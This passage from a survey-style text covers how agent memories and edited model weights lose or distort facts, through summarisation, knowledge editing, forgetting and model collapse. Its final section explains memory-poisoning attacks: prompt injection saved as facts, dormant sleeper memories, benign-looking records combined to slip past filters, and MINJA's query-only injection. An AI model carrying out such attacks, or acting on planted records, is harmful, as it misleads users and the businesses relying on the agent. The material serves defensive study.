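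Qualifiers are especially easy to lose. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) reports that 55% of memory entries drawn from conversational hearsay lost the signs that they were hearsay, compared with 7% of entries drawn from business email. To test whether format matters, Kwon wrote each of 60 claims in two ways, giving the source and degree of certainty either in labelled fields or in brackets within the sentence. A model then compressed each claim and seven other notes into a total of 25 or 12 words. Labels raised the share of claims that kept their qualifier from 14% to 30% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 41% to 56% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of Haiku's labelled claims still lost their qualifier, often because the model dropped the whole claim.

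Restoring the lost qualifiers as ordinary prose did not work in a pilot with ten notes. Kwon had the model repair eight of the notes before compression, which removed all four repairs written in brackets but only one of the four written as labelled lines. Eight notes are too few to prove anything, and Kwon took the result only as a reason to run the experiment with 60 claims. That experiment's evidence for labels is better but still limited, because an earlier version with ten claims found no reliable effect, all the models came from one developer, and the paper is a preprint by a single researcher.

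Keeping a conclusion without its basis can be worse than keeping neither. *FACTWASH* (2026) cites a finding that an agent may do worse with such a memory than with none, because it keeps a wrong answer without the information needed to correct it. The warehouse's 20-unit rule would be an example if the agent deleted the delivery time used to set it.

### Measuring drift

Rewrites can strengthen a claim as well as strip it. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the example of "I like mild spicy food", which becomes "likes spicy food", then "loves very spicy food", until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. They call this semantic drift and propose to measure it with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The drift is

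δ(M, K) = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

Here M is the current memory, K is an ideal record of the truth, E is the embedding model, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Since nobody has the ideal record, Lam and colleagues suggest using a ledger of raw observations instead.

This measure could easily miss the warehouse's error. The true note, "Supplier A delivers in 9 days", differs by one character from the false one, "Supplier A delivers in 2 days", and an embedding model may place them very close together. Suppose their similarity is 0.98, while the harmless paraphrase "Expect goods from Supplier A after nine days" has a similarity of only 0.90 to the true note. The false note would then show a drift of 0.02 and the paraphrase a drift of 0.10. In a store of a thousand notes, one wrong digit would barely move the vector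 for the whole store. Low drift therefore doesn't show that the facts are intact. For delivery times, comparing the numbers directly would be a better test.

The measure is part of a wider proposal, the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework (SSGM), which puts a layer of checks between the agent and its store. The layer rejects any write that contradicts protected core facts. When the agent reads, the layer filters out records that are stale, lack a trusted source or belong to another user. The store consists of a working memory that the agent can revise and an append-only log of raw observations. A periodic reconciliation step corrects the working memory against the log.

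Lam and colleagues argue that regular reconciliation keeps drift within bounds. If each update adds at most ε of drift, T updates add at most Tε. With reconciliation every N updates, the total stays within Nε plus whatever error reconciliation leaves behind. For ε = 0.0001, the limit after 5,000 updates is 0.5 without reconciliation, and 0.01 plus the leftover error with reconciliation every 100 updates.

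The proof assumes that reconciliation works and that no single update does much damage, which is most of what an engineer would want to know. The framework is conceptual, and Lam and colleagues report no experiments with it. They acknowledge that strict checks slow the agent down and may block real changes, such as a user's new address.

### When one rewrite erases the file

A single update can delete almost all of an agent's notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a language model rewrites the whole file of accumulated strategies at each step. At step 60, the file held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with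 no file. The researchers call this context collapse.

To prevent this loss, ACE stores the notes as separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed. After a task, the model proposes a few new items or changes, and ordinary code merges them into the file. Since the model never rewrites the whole file, one bad update cannot erase unrelated notes.

The researchers observed context collapse in a single case, but they also directly tested the remedy, itemised updates. On AppWorld's standard test, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 53.3% without notes, 56.9% with a version of ACE that lacked itemised updates, and 70.3% with the full method. Most of the gain therefore came from how the agent updated its notes.

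Itemised updates do not keep false notes out. When labelling terms in financial reports, an agent using ACE without access to correct answers scored 67.3%, compared with 70.7% for the unaided model. ACE also removes duplicates by comparing embeddings, so a loose threshold could merge a 2-day note with a 9-day one.

### Summaries compared with raw records

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, compared distilled lessons with the raw records behind them. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it could already solve without memory, and had it write down lessons. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, but when it updated them after every puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. The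 solutions were correct, so bad input can't explain the fall.

The drop from 100% overstates the damage because the team had picked puzzles that the model was known to solve. A larger test gives a fairer estimate, using 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten runs without memory. The model's average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten.

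To find out which part of the process does the harm, the team restricted what the model could do at each update and measured accuracy after 400 steps:

| How the agent updates its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Edits existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones hidden while it writes | 70.0% |
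| Keeps the raw records and writes no notes | 76.6% |

Editing notes and showing the agent its old notes look about equally harmful, although the researchers mainly blame editing. Banning edits while still allowing deletions raised accuracy by 20.8 points, and hiding the old notes from an agent that only adds notes raised it by 20.0. Old notes probably bias new ones, much as self-graded records do in the Echo Gap. Even with the old notes hidden, accuracy stayed 6.6 points below that of the raw records, which suggests that some knowledge is lost the first time a model summarises it.

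More capable models had the same problem. When four of them were free to manage their own notes, each improved, peaked and then declined. Measuring from the peak of a noisy series exaggerates the decline, so it is safer to compare each model's final score with its score without memory. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ended 10 points below that baseline, GLM 5.2 ended level with it, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points above it.

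Raw records also did well in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with all the raw records, and between 58% and 85% with methods that distil lessons. But on AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE and at most 70% with raw records.

Repeated rewriting can even correct a mistaken lesson. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent in ALFWorld that had run out of moves while searching for an apple and a potato. After later searches found such objects, the agent revised its notes to attribute the earlier failures to the number of moves that searching takes. In the same run, a useful lesson about desk lamps survived many rewrites while the details of individual episodes faded. These examples were selected from one run, so they show that rewriting can work but not how often it does. Both papers are also preprints about skill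 at tasks. A lesson about desk lamps may survive summarising better than a delivery time, which is useless if one digit changes.

### What an agent can notice after a reset

Discarding the raw records also makes errors harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues built CORAL, an agent with one tool for saving its plan and verified facts and another for clearing its context, the model's current input. After a reset, the context contains only the agent's instructions, the question and what it saved. To test whether the agent would notice an error, the researchers altered a saved entry by hand in GAIA runs that had been going well.

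When the plan was altered right after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the false plan to the end, because it had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict the plan. When a fact was altered several steps after the agent had established it, the agent often caught the error, because the search results behind the fact were still in its context. When a fact that the agent had saved before a reset was altered, the agent never recovered, because the reset had discarded those results.

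Zhu and colleagues call this last kind of error undetectable in principle, which is true of an agent that only reasons about what it has saved. An agent could find the mistake by searching again, but CORAL treats its saved facts as settled and so has little reason to. The study was qualitative and didn't measure how often agents catch errors midway through a task.

### Keeping the originals

These results support keeping the original observations alongside the summaries and writing each new summary from the originals. If each rewrite preserves a given detail 90% of the time, the detail has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten rewrites, each made from the previous one. A summary written from the originals has a 90% chance of including the detail, however many summaries came before, and if it leaves the detail out, the next one may restore it.

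Storing the originals takes little space. A million tokens of text take up about 4 megabytes, so an agent that produced that much every day would fill about 1.5 gigabytes in a year. The larger burden is the computation needed to read them. Even ACE's notes, which are much shorter than a full history, raised the input per AppWorld query from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. Caching, which reuses earlier computation on repeated text, can avoid much of this extra work, but it helps less when the agent pulls different records from a log each time.

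The agent also has to find the right record. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* points out that a fact can be in the store but hard to retrieve, because a similarity search does not test conditions. A search for Supplier A's delivery time might return forty notes about deliveries without showing which is the latest. Keeping a complete history can also make a mistake harder to notice. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, an agent with a complete history mistakenly decided that the company in a question was Coca-Cola, searched for more than thirty turns on that basis and gave up. CORAL, which had saved each fact after confirming it, found the answer.

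Summaries therefore work best as a guide to the originals. Zhu and colleagues propose saving each fact with a pointer to its evidence, so that the agent can check the fact again after a reset. Storage is limited, so an agent may have to delete some raw records. It should start with those it could easily replace, such as the warehouse's stock counts, and keep those it couldn't, such as the record of the phone call with Ana, for longer.

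## How changing the weights damages what a model knows

Many facts share the same weights in a model, so storing one fact can unintentionally change others, even when the new fact is true. An agent that keeps its original records can use them to rewrite a bad summary, but a model's weights contain no such records.

The two main ways to change a model's weights are targeted editing, which calculates a small change meant for a single fact, and training on new examples, which usually changes a large share of the parameters. The side effects of targeted editing are easier to understand because a person can work them out on paper.

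### Facts as keys and values

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, built mainly from two weight matrices. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added noise to the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model often lost the answer, and restored its internal signals one at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one signal in a middle layer, at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that word came through the feed-forward networks.

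The researchers therefore treated the second matrix of such a network, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. A key k is the vector that enters the matrix when the model reads a subject, and the value Wk is the vector that comes out, carrying what the model recalls about that subject. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a fact by replacing W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

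k* is the key of the subject, and v* is the value that would make the model give the new answer. The matrix's current output for k* is Wk*, so the edit has to change that output by v* − Wk*. C = KKᵀ summarises the keys of other text, which are the columns of K. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number that scales the edit so that W′k* equals v*.

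To correct "Supplier A delivers in 2 days" inside a model, ROME would feed the model 50 short random texts that end in "Supplier A" and average the resulting vectors to get a key, k*. An optimiser would then search for a value, v*, that makes "9 days" the likely answer. The search includes a penalty for changing how the model completes "Supplier A is a", because the key depends on the subject and not on the question. The edited layer uses the same key to retrieve anything else it stores about Supplier A, such as its address or minimum order, so a new value for the delivery time can disturb those facts too.

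### How an edit leaks into other facts

The formula also shows what happens to every other key. For a key k, the output changes by the intended change multiplied by

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Suppose C is the identity matrix, which has no effect, and keys have only two components. If Supplier A's key is (1, 0) and Supplier B's is (0.6, 0.8), the fraction is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so 60% of the change meant for Supplier A leaks into Supplier B. The leak is zero only if the two keys are at right angles.

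C is meant to reduce such leaks. If the engineer computes C from these two keys, C⁻¹k* becomes (1, −0.75) and the leak into Supplier B falls to zero. But a third supplier outside the sample, with the key (0, 1), now receives −75% of the change. If the sample includes all three keys, 37% of the change leaks into Supplier B and −29% into the third supplier. This is the smallest total squared error possible. No choice of C removes both leaks, because three keys in a two-dimensional space can't all be independent. A real matrix has thousands of dimensions, but a large model stores far more facts than that.

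MEMIT, a 2022 successor to ROME, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It balances new facts against old ones by minimising a weighted sum of the error on the new facts and the error on a sample of old ones. AlphaEdit restricts the weight change to directions in which the sampled old keys have almost no component, so the outputs for those keys barely move. Both methods protect old knowledge only to the extent that the sample represents it.

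An edit can also change too few facts. If the model learns that Supplier A takes 9 days to deliver, it should also raise the reorder level from 20 units to 90, but nothing in the formula makes it do so. An edit can even miss the same fact stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested several editing methods in 2023 and found that the methods did not consistently change related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

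### Why thousands of edits break a model

The damage from many small edits can add up. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in 20 rounds of 100. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who tested distilled lessons on ARC-AGI puzzles.) The edits came from CounterFact, a collection of statements that are deliberately false so that the model won't already believe them. After each round, the team checked whether the model gave the new answers and how well it did on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Both scores held steady in the early rounds, fell quickly after round 10, and were close to zero by round 20.

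To explain the collapse, the researchers split each weight matrix into simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the input's component along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the strength σᵢ, and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The vectors vᵢ and uᵢ are the matrix's singular directions, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest.

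The model's general ability depended heavily on the strongest parts of its matrices. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the matrices from only the parts that made up the top 5% of total strength, the model recovered about 63% of its original performance. Random changes to the strongest directions also cut performance sharply, while changes of the same size to the weakest had little effect. Over the 20 rounds of editing, the strongest directions gradually turned until they were nearly at right angles to where they had started.

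The timing doesn't prove that this rotation caused the collapse. One of the team's two measures, which compares the strongest parts of the matrix as a whole before and after editing, dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance had already been falling for several rounds. A more direct test is to protect the strong directions and see whether the model still collapses.

The team's method, REVIVE, takes the update that any editing method proposes and writes it as a grid of numbers αᵢⱼ, where αᵢⱼ measures how much the update sends from input direction j to output direction i. It protects the k strongest directions by setting αᵢⱼ to zero whenever i or j is among them, so the edit changes the matrix only through the weaker directions. In a matrix with two directions, one of them protected, only one of the four numbers is kept.

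The team tested REVIVE with 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in rounds of 100. ZsRE in the table is a second collection of facts, and NSE is another editing method.

| Editing method | New answer preferred (CounterFact) | Also when reworded | Neighbouring facts kept | New answer given (ZsRE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.0% | 9.4% | 89.7% | 35.7% |
| MEMIT | 62.3% | 55.0% | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6% | 84.6% | 62.2% | 83.5% |
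| NSE | 77.6% | 44.4% | 86.1% | 45.6% |
| NSE with REVIVE | 98.9% | 92.3% | 65.7% | 94.4% |

MEMIT's 62.3% on CounterFact is a weaker result than it looks, because the benchmark measures only whether the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A model that produces gibberish should score about 50%. On ZsRE, which requires the model to produce the answer itself, MEMIT got almost nothing right.

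Models edited with REVIVE kept about 86% of their GLUE performance after 10,000 edits. Without it, the performance of models edited with MEMIT had collapsed by 3,000 edits, and that of models edited with AlphaEdit by 8,000. In a test with 20,000 CounterFact edits, adding REVIVE raised edit success by an average of 75% relative to the same methods without it.

The column for neighbouring facts matters most for a world model, and it shows the weakest result. These are true facts about similar subjects, which the edits should have left unchanged. With MEMIT and REVIVE, the model still preferred the true answer in 62.2% of cases, compared with 89.7% before any edits. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model lost more than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. A model can still read and reason well after thousands of edits while many of its beliefs about similar subjects have become unreliable.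 NSE alone kept more neighbouring facts, but Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because many of its edits failed to change the model.

### Editing from the original weights

Ten thousand edits do much less harm when a method calculates them together. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why by tracking how large the weights can grow. Their argument works even when the weight matrix is a single number w. Let every key be 1, let the old knowledge count as one key, and take the worst case, in which the target of every edit is an increase of 1.

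A method that ignores earlier edits balances each new key against the old knowledge alone, so each edit adds 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and after 100 edits w has grown by 50. A method that also protects the keys of earlier edits adds only 1/(t + 1) at edit t, because each edit leaves more to preserve, and w grows by about 4.2. Calculating all 100 edits together from the original w gives a total change of 100/(100 + 1), or 0.99. In general, the upper limit on growth rises in proportion to the number of edits for the first method, rises with the logarithm of that number for the second, and stays constant for the joint calculation.

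In practice, edits arrive one at a time. Liu and colleagues derive an update that gives the same result as the joint calculation after every edit. It needs the original weights, not just the latest edited ones, and a running sum that summarises all the keys so far.

The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B with 10,000 CounterFact edits, applied one at a time. The model gave the new answer 91.3% of the time. It scored 70.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. But it gave the new answer to reworded questions only 49.0% of the time. On prompts that the edits should not have affected, it kept its original answer only 8.8% of the time, and that figure was already down to 11.3% after 1,000 edits, the earliest point for which the paper lists results. This measure is stricter than the one in the table above, because the original answer has to remain the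 model's top choice, but the result suggests that stable weights don't guarantee that neighbouring facts stay accurate.

The theory's limits hold only if the keys and the requested changes stay below a fixed size. When the team ran MEMIT with protection for earlier edits, its weights grew explosively at around 6,000 edits, despite the logarithmic limit, because by then the requested changes were growing along with the weights. The joint method avoids this by taking its keys and targets from the original model, though the exact match with the joint calculation holds only if edits to one layer don't affect the targets of the next. The paper is a preprint, and nobody has independently replicated its results.

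Liu and colleagues are sceptical of methods that, like REVIVE, filter an update after another method has calculated it. In their analysis, the limit on growth depends on the underlying editing method, and the four filters they tested postponed collapse by only a few hundred edits. They did not test REVIVE, and their tests are hard to compare with those of Zhang and colleagues, who applied 100 edits at a time and so made 10,000 edits in 100 updates. In one layer of GPT-J, an older model, the size of the weights rose from 106 to 20,947 over those updates without REVIVE. With REVIVE, it rose to 154 over the first 2,000 edits and then by only 2 or 3 for each further 2,000, ending at 163.

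Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, prevent such growth by multiplying the old matrix W by an orthogonal matrix R, whereas the methods so far all add something to W. R rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so the new matrix RW has the same overall size as W. It also has the same condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value, which measures how unevenly it stretches its inputs. They report a 12% improvement over existing methods in sequential editing, with about 96% of general ability preserved.

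Stable size does not guarantee accuracy. A rotation by 90 degrees also leaves the size and the condition number unchanged, but it turns the output (1, 0) into (0, 1) and makes the output for every fact wrong. The method works only because Xu and colleagues choose the R that best preserves a sample of old outputs while producing the new ones, so it depends on its sample much as MEMIT does.

### Training on lessons the model wrote itself

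Ordinary training has the same problem on a larger scale. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as a drop in a model's performance on previously learned data or tasks, caused by training on new data. The training examples contain only the new material, so they don't penalise the model for forgetting the old.

A self-modifying system can damage its own knowledge. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), the paper that introduced SEAL, tested the model by training it on its own examples for one passage after another. Performance on earlier passages gradually declined as these edits to the weights accumulated. The researchers had not trained SEAL to retain old knowledge, and they presented the test as a baseline. *STABLE* (2025) attributes the decline to the lack of any check that could reject a harmful edit.

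The SEAL paper suggests that the model could also write test questions about each passage while it still has the text, and use them later to check what it remembers. This would help detect forgetting but not misreading. If the warehouse agent misunderstood the supplier's email, it would write the same wrong figure, "2 days", into both the lesson and the answer key.

### Improvement followed by collapse

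A model can forget even when it isn't trained on new material. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem several times, a program tested its code, and the training algorithm, REINFORCE, made successful kinds of attempts more likely. In one long run, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200, although the problems and the reward stayed the same. According to Lin, training first sharpened useful habits, then narrowed the model to a few brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards.

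That curve comes from a single run, but smaller rises and falls also appeared in shorter runs with different random seeds and with a 3-billion-parameter model. A common safeguard, penalising the model for moving away from a reference version, did not prevent them. In three consecutive runs of 50 steps, the unpenalised model ended at 6%, 75% and 22%, while a model with a strong penalty ended at 7%, 10% and 8%. Each run used the model from the end of the previous run as its reference, so the penalty kept the model close to a version that had already deteriorated.

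Lin also tested a system called CARE, which works between training runs. A memory records what each training strategy did to the model. A gate then decides whether to reuse the strategy, adapt it, try it in a shorter run or reject it. A third part adjusts the gate when its predictions fail. Lin designed the gate to protect several abilities at once, but the version in the main experiments used only one number, the ratio of a run's final score to its peak.

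In a short test with three runs in a row, the gate did slightly worse than having no gate. The average final score was 22.5% without CARE and 15.7% with the memory and gate, though the ranges overlapped. Lin believes that the gate had seen too few runs to judge well. The full system scored 22.0%. Over ten runs of 20 steps, CARE raised the 3-billion-parameter model's final score from 4.9% to 9.5%. The gain was statistically significant but the sample was only five seeds. The 7-billion-parameter model gained little:

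| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Average final score | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2 to 18.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 13.8% | 2.8 to 27.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1 to 28.0 | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7 to 25.1 | 5 |
| GRPO with CARE | 20.4% | 10.9 to 28.6 | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0 to 28.1 | 3 |

Early stopping carries forward the best version from each run and ends the next run about three steps after the step at which the previous run peaked. GRPO is a related training algorithm that scores each attempt against the others on the same problem. The average for GRPO with early stopping is low because one of its three seeds, which had been doing well until the ninth run, fell to zero in the tenth.

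CARE's weakness is largely its timing. The drop typically began around step 17 of 20, but the gate checked the model only after step 20, when the damage was done. The version of the model that training started from also made a large difference. Lin restarted training from three points in the long training run. After 20 steps, the model restarted from the peak at step 50 scored 81%, the one from step 100 scored 77%, and the one from step 150 scored zero.

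These comparisons need caution because the scores depend on how Lin measured them. After five runs, CARE scored 20.0% and plain training 12.3% in one evaluation, but in another CARE scored 26.8% and plain training 41.5%. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.0% in a single evaluation, higher than the average for any method in the table, so most of this training left the model no better than before. The study is a preprint by a single researcher. It shows that training can destroy programming skill a model had, which is only indirect evidence about factual knowledge.

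### Using the model as its own teacher

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, reduce forgetting by changing what the model learns from. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given text word for word, including a style it would never have used. With self-distillation, the model plays two roles. As the teacher, it sees a question together with a good example answer. As the student, it sees only the question. The student writes an answer in its own words, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. The basic loss is

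L = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

where the sum runs over possible answers y, P(y) is the student's probability of giving the answer and Q(y) is the teacher's. The loss is zero when the two agree. (In practice, the researchers got better results with P and Q swapped.) Because the teacher is the same model with extra information, its answers stay close to what the model would have written anyway, and training has less to change.

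To test this on facts, the team used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the 7-billion-parameter model had never seen. Some questions were directly about the articles. Others tested ripple effects by depending on the articles indirectly, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
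|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles themselves | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Unchanged model, given the right article | 91% | 100% |

When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while with ordinary fine-tuning the model lost much of each skill once training moved on to the next. But self-distillation takes about four times as long to train, and it depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it beat fine-tuning by 7 points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by 4 points with a 7-billion one, but did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion one. The researchers also report that some forgetting remains.

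Self-distillation protects what the model already knew, but it doesn't check whether the new material is true. If the warehouse agent used it to learn "Supplier A delivers in 2 days", the model would probably apply the false delivery time more consistently than after ordinary fine-tuning, including when it sets reorder levels. The last row of the table also shows that a text store can do at least as well when it returns the right record, without changing the weights.

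### Training each generation on the last one's text

Model collapse, the damage from training on text that earlier models generated, can occur even if each model learns well. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on text written by the model before it. Rare content disappeared first, and later the output became repetitive and strange. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

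Sampling alone can cause the first stage. Suppose 1% of a supplier's deliveries arrive damaged, and a model that has learned this rate exactly generates 100 delivery records to train its successor. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them mentions damage. If the successor learns only from those records, it will predict that damage never happens, and so will every later model trained the same way.

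In the main version of this experiment, each generation's text replaced the data before it. Keeping the real data changes the result. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when a random 10% of the original data stayed in the mix. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing data with accumulating it, so that each new model trains on the real data and on everything generated since. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they could calculate the difference. If E is the error of the first model, the error after n generations is nE when new data replace the old. When the data accumulate, it is at most about

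E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65E. After ten generations, replacing gives ten times the original error and accumulating about 1.55 times. The team saw the same contrast in experiments with language models and image generators.

The calculation assumes that each generation's errors are random and so partly cancel out, but a mistake the model makes every time does not cancel. If the model always writes "2 days" for Supplier A, then after ten generations of accumulated text, only the original tenth of the data will have the correct figure.

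Later work also shows that self-generated text can be useful. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, reports that a model with a fixed amount of human text can generate more training data from it and improve its own basic abilities without help from a stronger model. The model still starts from real text, which fits the findings on accumulation. The main danger is losing access to real data, and a self-modifying system takes that risk if it deletes its records after training on them.

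### Damage that has no location

In a text store, a person who finds a false delivery time can correct that line without touching the others. In the example with two keys, the edit for Supplier A moved the model's answer about Supplier B by 60% of the intended change. A second edit can correct the answer about Supplier B, but it also undoes 36% of the original change to Supplier A. A third edit restores Supplier A but shifts the answer about Supplier B again, by 22% of the original change. With only two facts, the errors shrink with each repair, but in a real model each repair also disturbs facts that nobody is checking.

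The damage is hard to see for the same reason. Nobody can search the weights for false statements, and a general test can miss them, as when GLUE scores held up while neighbouring facts became unreliable. The weights don't record which edit did the harm either. After many additive edits, the matrix is

W = W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + ΔW₃ + …

and the model contains only the total. An engineer who had saved ΔW₂ separately could subtract it, but the editing method may have calculated every later update on the assumption that it was there.

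## How an attacker can plant false beliefs

An attacker can make a self-modifying system believe something false by putting the falsehood somewhere the system will read it and letting the system write it down. Security researchers call this memory poisoning, and it doesn't require the attacker to change the system's files or weights directly.

Suppose a web page states that Supplier A now delivers in 2 days. The warehouse agent reads the page while comparing suppliers and saves "Supplier A delivers in 2 days". Three weeks later, it searches its saved notes for delivery times, finds this one and sets the reorder level to 20 units. The agent might have doubted an unfamiliar web page, but the note doesn't mention the page, so it looks just like a delivery time the agent measured itself.

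Memory poisoning often builds on prompt injection, in which a model treats text inside a document or web page as an instruction. An ordinary injection stops working when the session ends, but a saved one can affect every later session that retrieves it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, a news report from August 2026, describes a threat model from Forcepoint's research team in which an agent saves hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and still trusts it weeks later in unrelated tasks. The text doesn't always need to contain an instruction, because an agent that saves whatever seems useful could pick up the false delivery time from an ordinary sentence.

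The damage planted content does depends on how it enters the agent's memory store and how the store keeps text. In tests of ten agents, *MemPoison* (2026) found that planted content did more damage when it came from tools or other agents than when it came from the user. Stores that kept text in intact chunks were the most vulnerable. Summarising weakened the planted content somewhat, and stores that broke text into separate facts were comparatively resistant. The rewriting that removes true details from an agent's notes can therefore remove some false ones too. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds that eagerly writing to memory and retrieving from it helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

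### How planted falsehoods differ from mistakes

An attacker chooses the false belief that does the most damage or brings the most profit, whereas an agent that misreads an email by accident can get any detail wrong, and the error may not matter much. A rival of Supplier A, for example, would gain nothing from planting a wrong postcode but a lot from planting a note that Supplier A's goods arrive late.

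A planted record can also lie dormant. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies "sleeper memory poisoning", in which a manipulated document, web page or code repository leads an assistant to store a fabricated memory that influences it later. *DriftGuard* (2026) lists attacks whose planted memories take effect only when a sensitive topic comes up or after further sessions. Someone who checks the agent's behaviour right after it reads the document would see nothing wrong.

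Attackers can shape false records to fit what the agent already believes. According to *MemIncept*, a record strong enough to change an agent's behaviour often looks malicious, while a harmless-looking one often has little effect. The paper's attack therefore uses a set of harmless-looking records that work together. In the warehouse, one note might state that Supplier A has opened a local depot, and another that local depots deliver in 2 days. Neither note gives a delivery time for Supplier A, so a filter that examines them one at a time has little reason to flag either. The agent itself then falsely concludes that Supplier A delivers in 2 days, and stores that as a derived record.

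An attacker can also plant records of past tasks, as well as facts. An agent that learns from such records may imitate one describing a task that supposedly went well. *MemoryGraft* (2025) reports that poisoned records of this kind lastingly changed an agent's behaviour without a special trigger.

### The dispute over MINJA

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, the best-known attack of this kind. The attacker has no access to the agent's memory bank and only asks questions and reads the answers, as any user could. The agent saves these exchanges and later retrieves some of them as worked examples when it answers other people, so a malicious exchange can mislead a user who has never had contact with the attacker.

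In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) summarise the reported results as an injection success rate above 95% (how often the malicious record gets into the memory) and an attack success rate of 70% (how often it then produces the result the attacker wanted). They object that these rates come from idealised conditions. They tested the attack themselves on agents that answer questions about health records, using the MIMIC-III clinical dataset and three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The attack was much less effective when the memory already held legitimate records.

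A crowded store could have this effect simply because its records compete to be retrieved. Suppose an agent retrieves the four records most similar to a question. If the store holds three genuine records and one planted one, the agent always retrieves the planted one. If 20 genuine records match the question equally well, the planted one has a 4 in 21 (19%) chance of being retrieved, and it would appear beside three genuine records. An attacker who can guess the question may be able to improve those odds by planting a record that matches it more closely.

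The MINJA paper also claims "realistic constraints", but it means that the attacker needs no special access, while Sunil and colleagues want the store to be realistic. Both can be right, and together they suggest that a new agent is most at risk, because its store is nearly empty. However, the health-record tests used small or older models, and the paper reporting them is a preprint.

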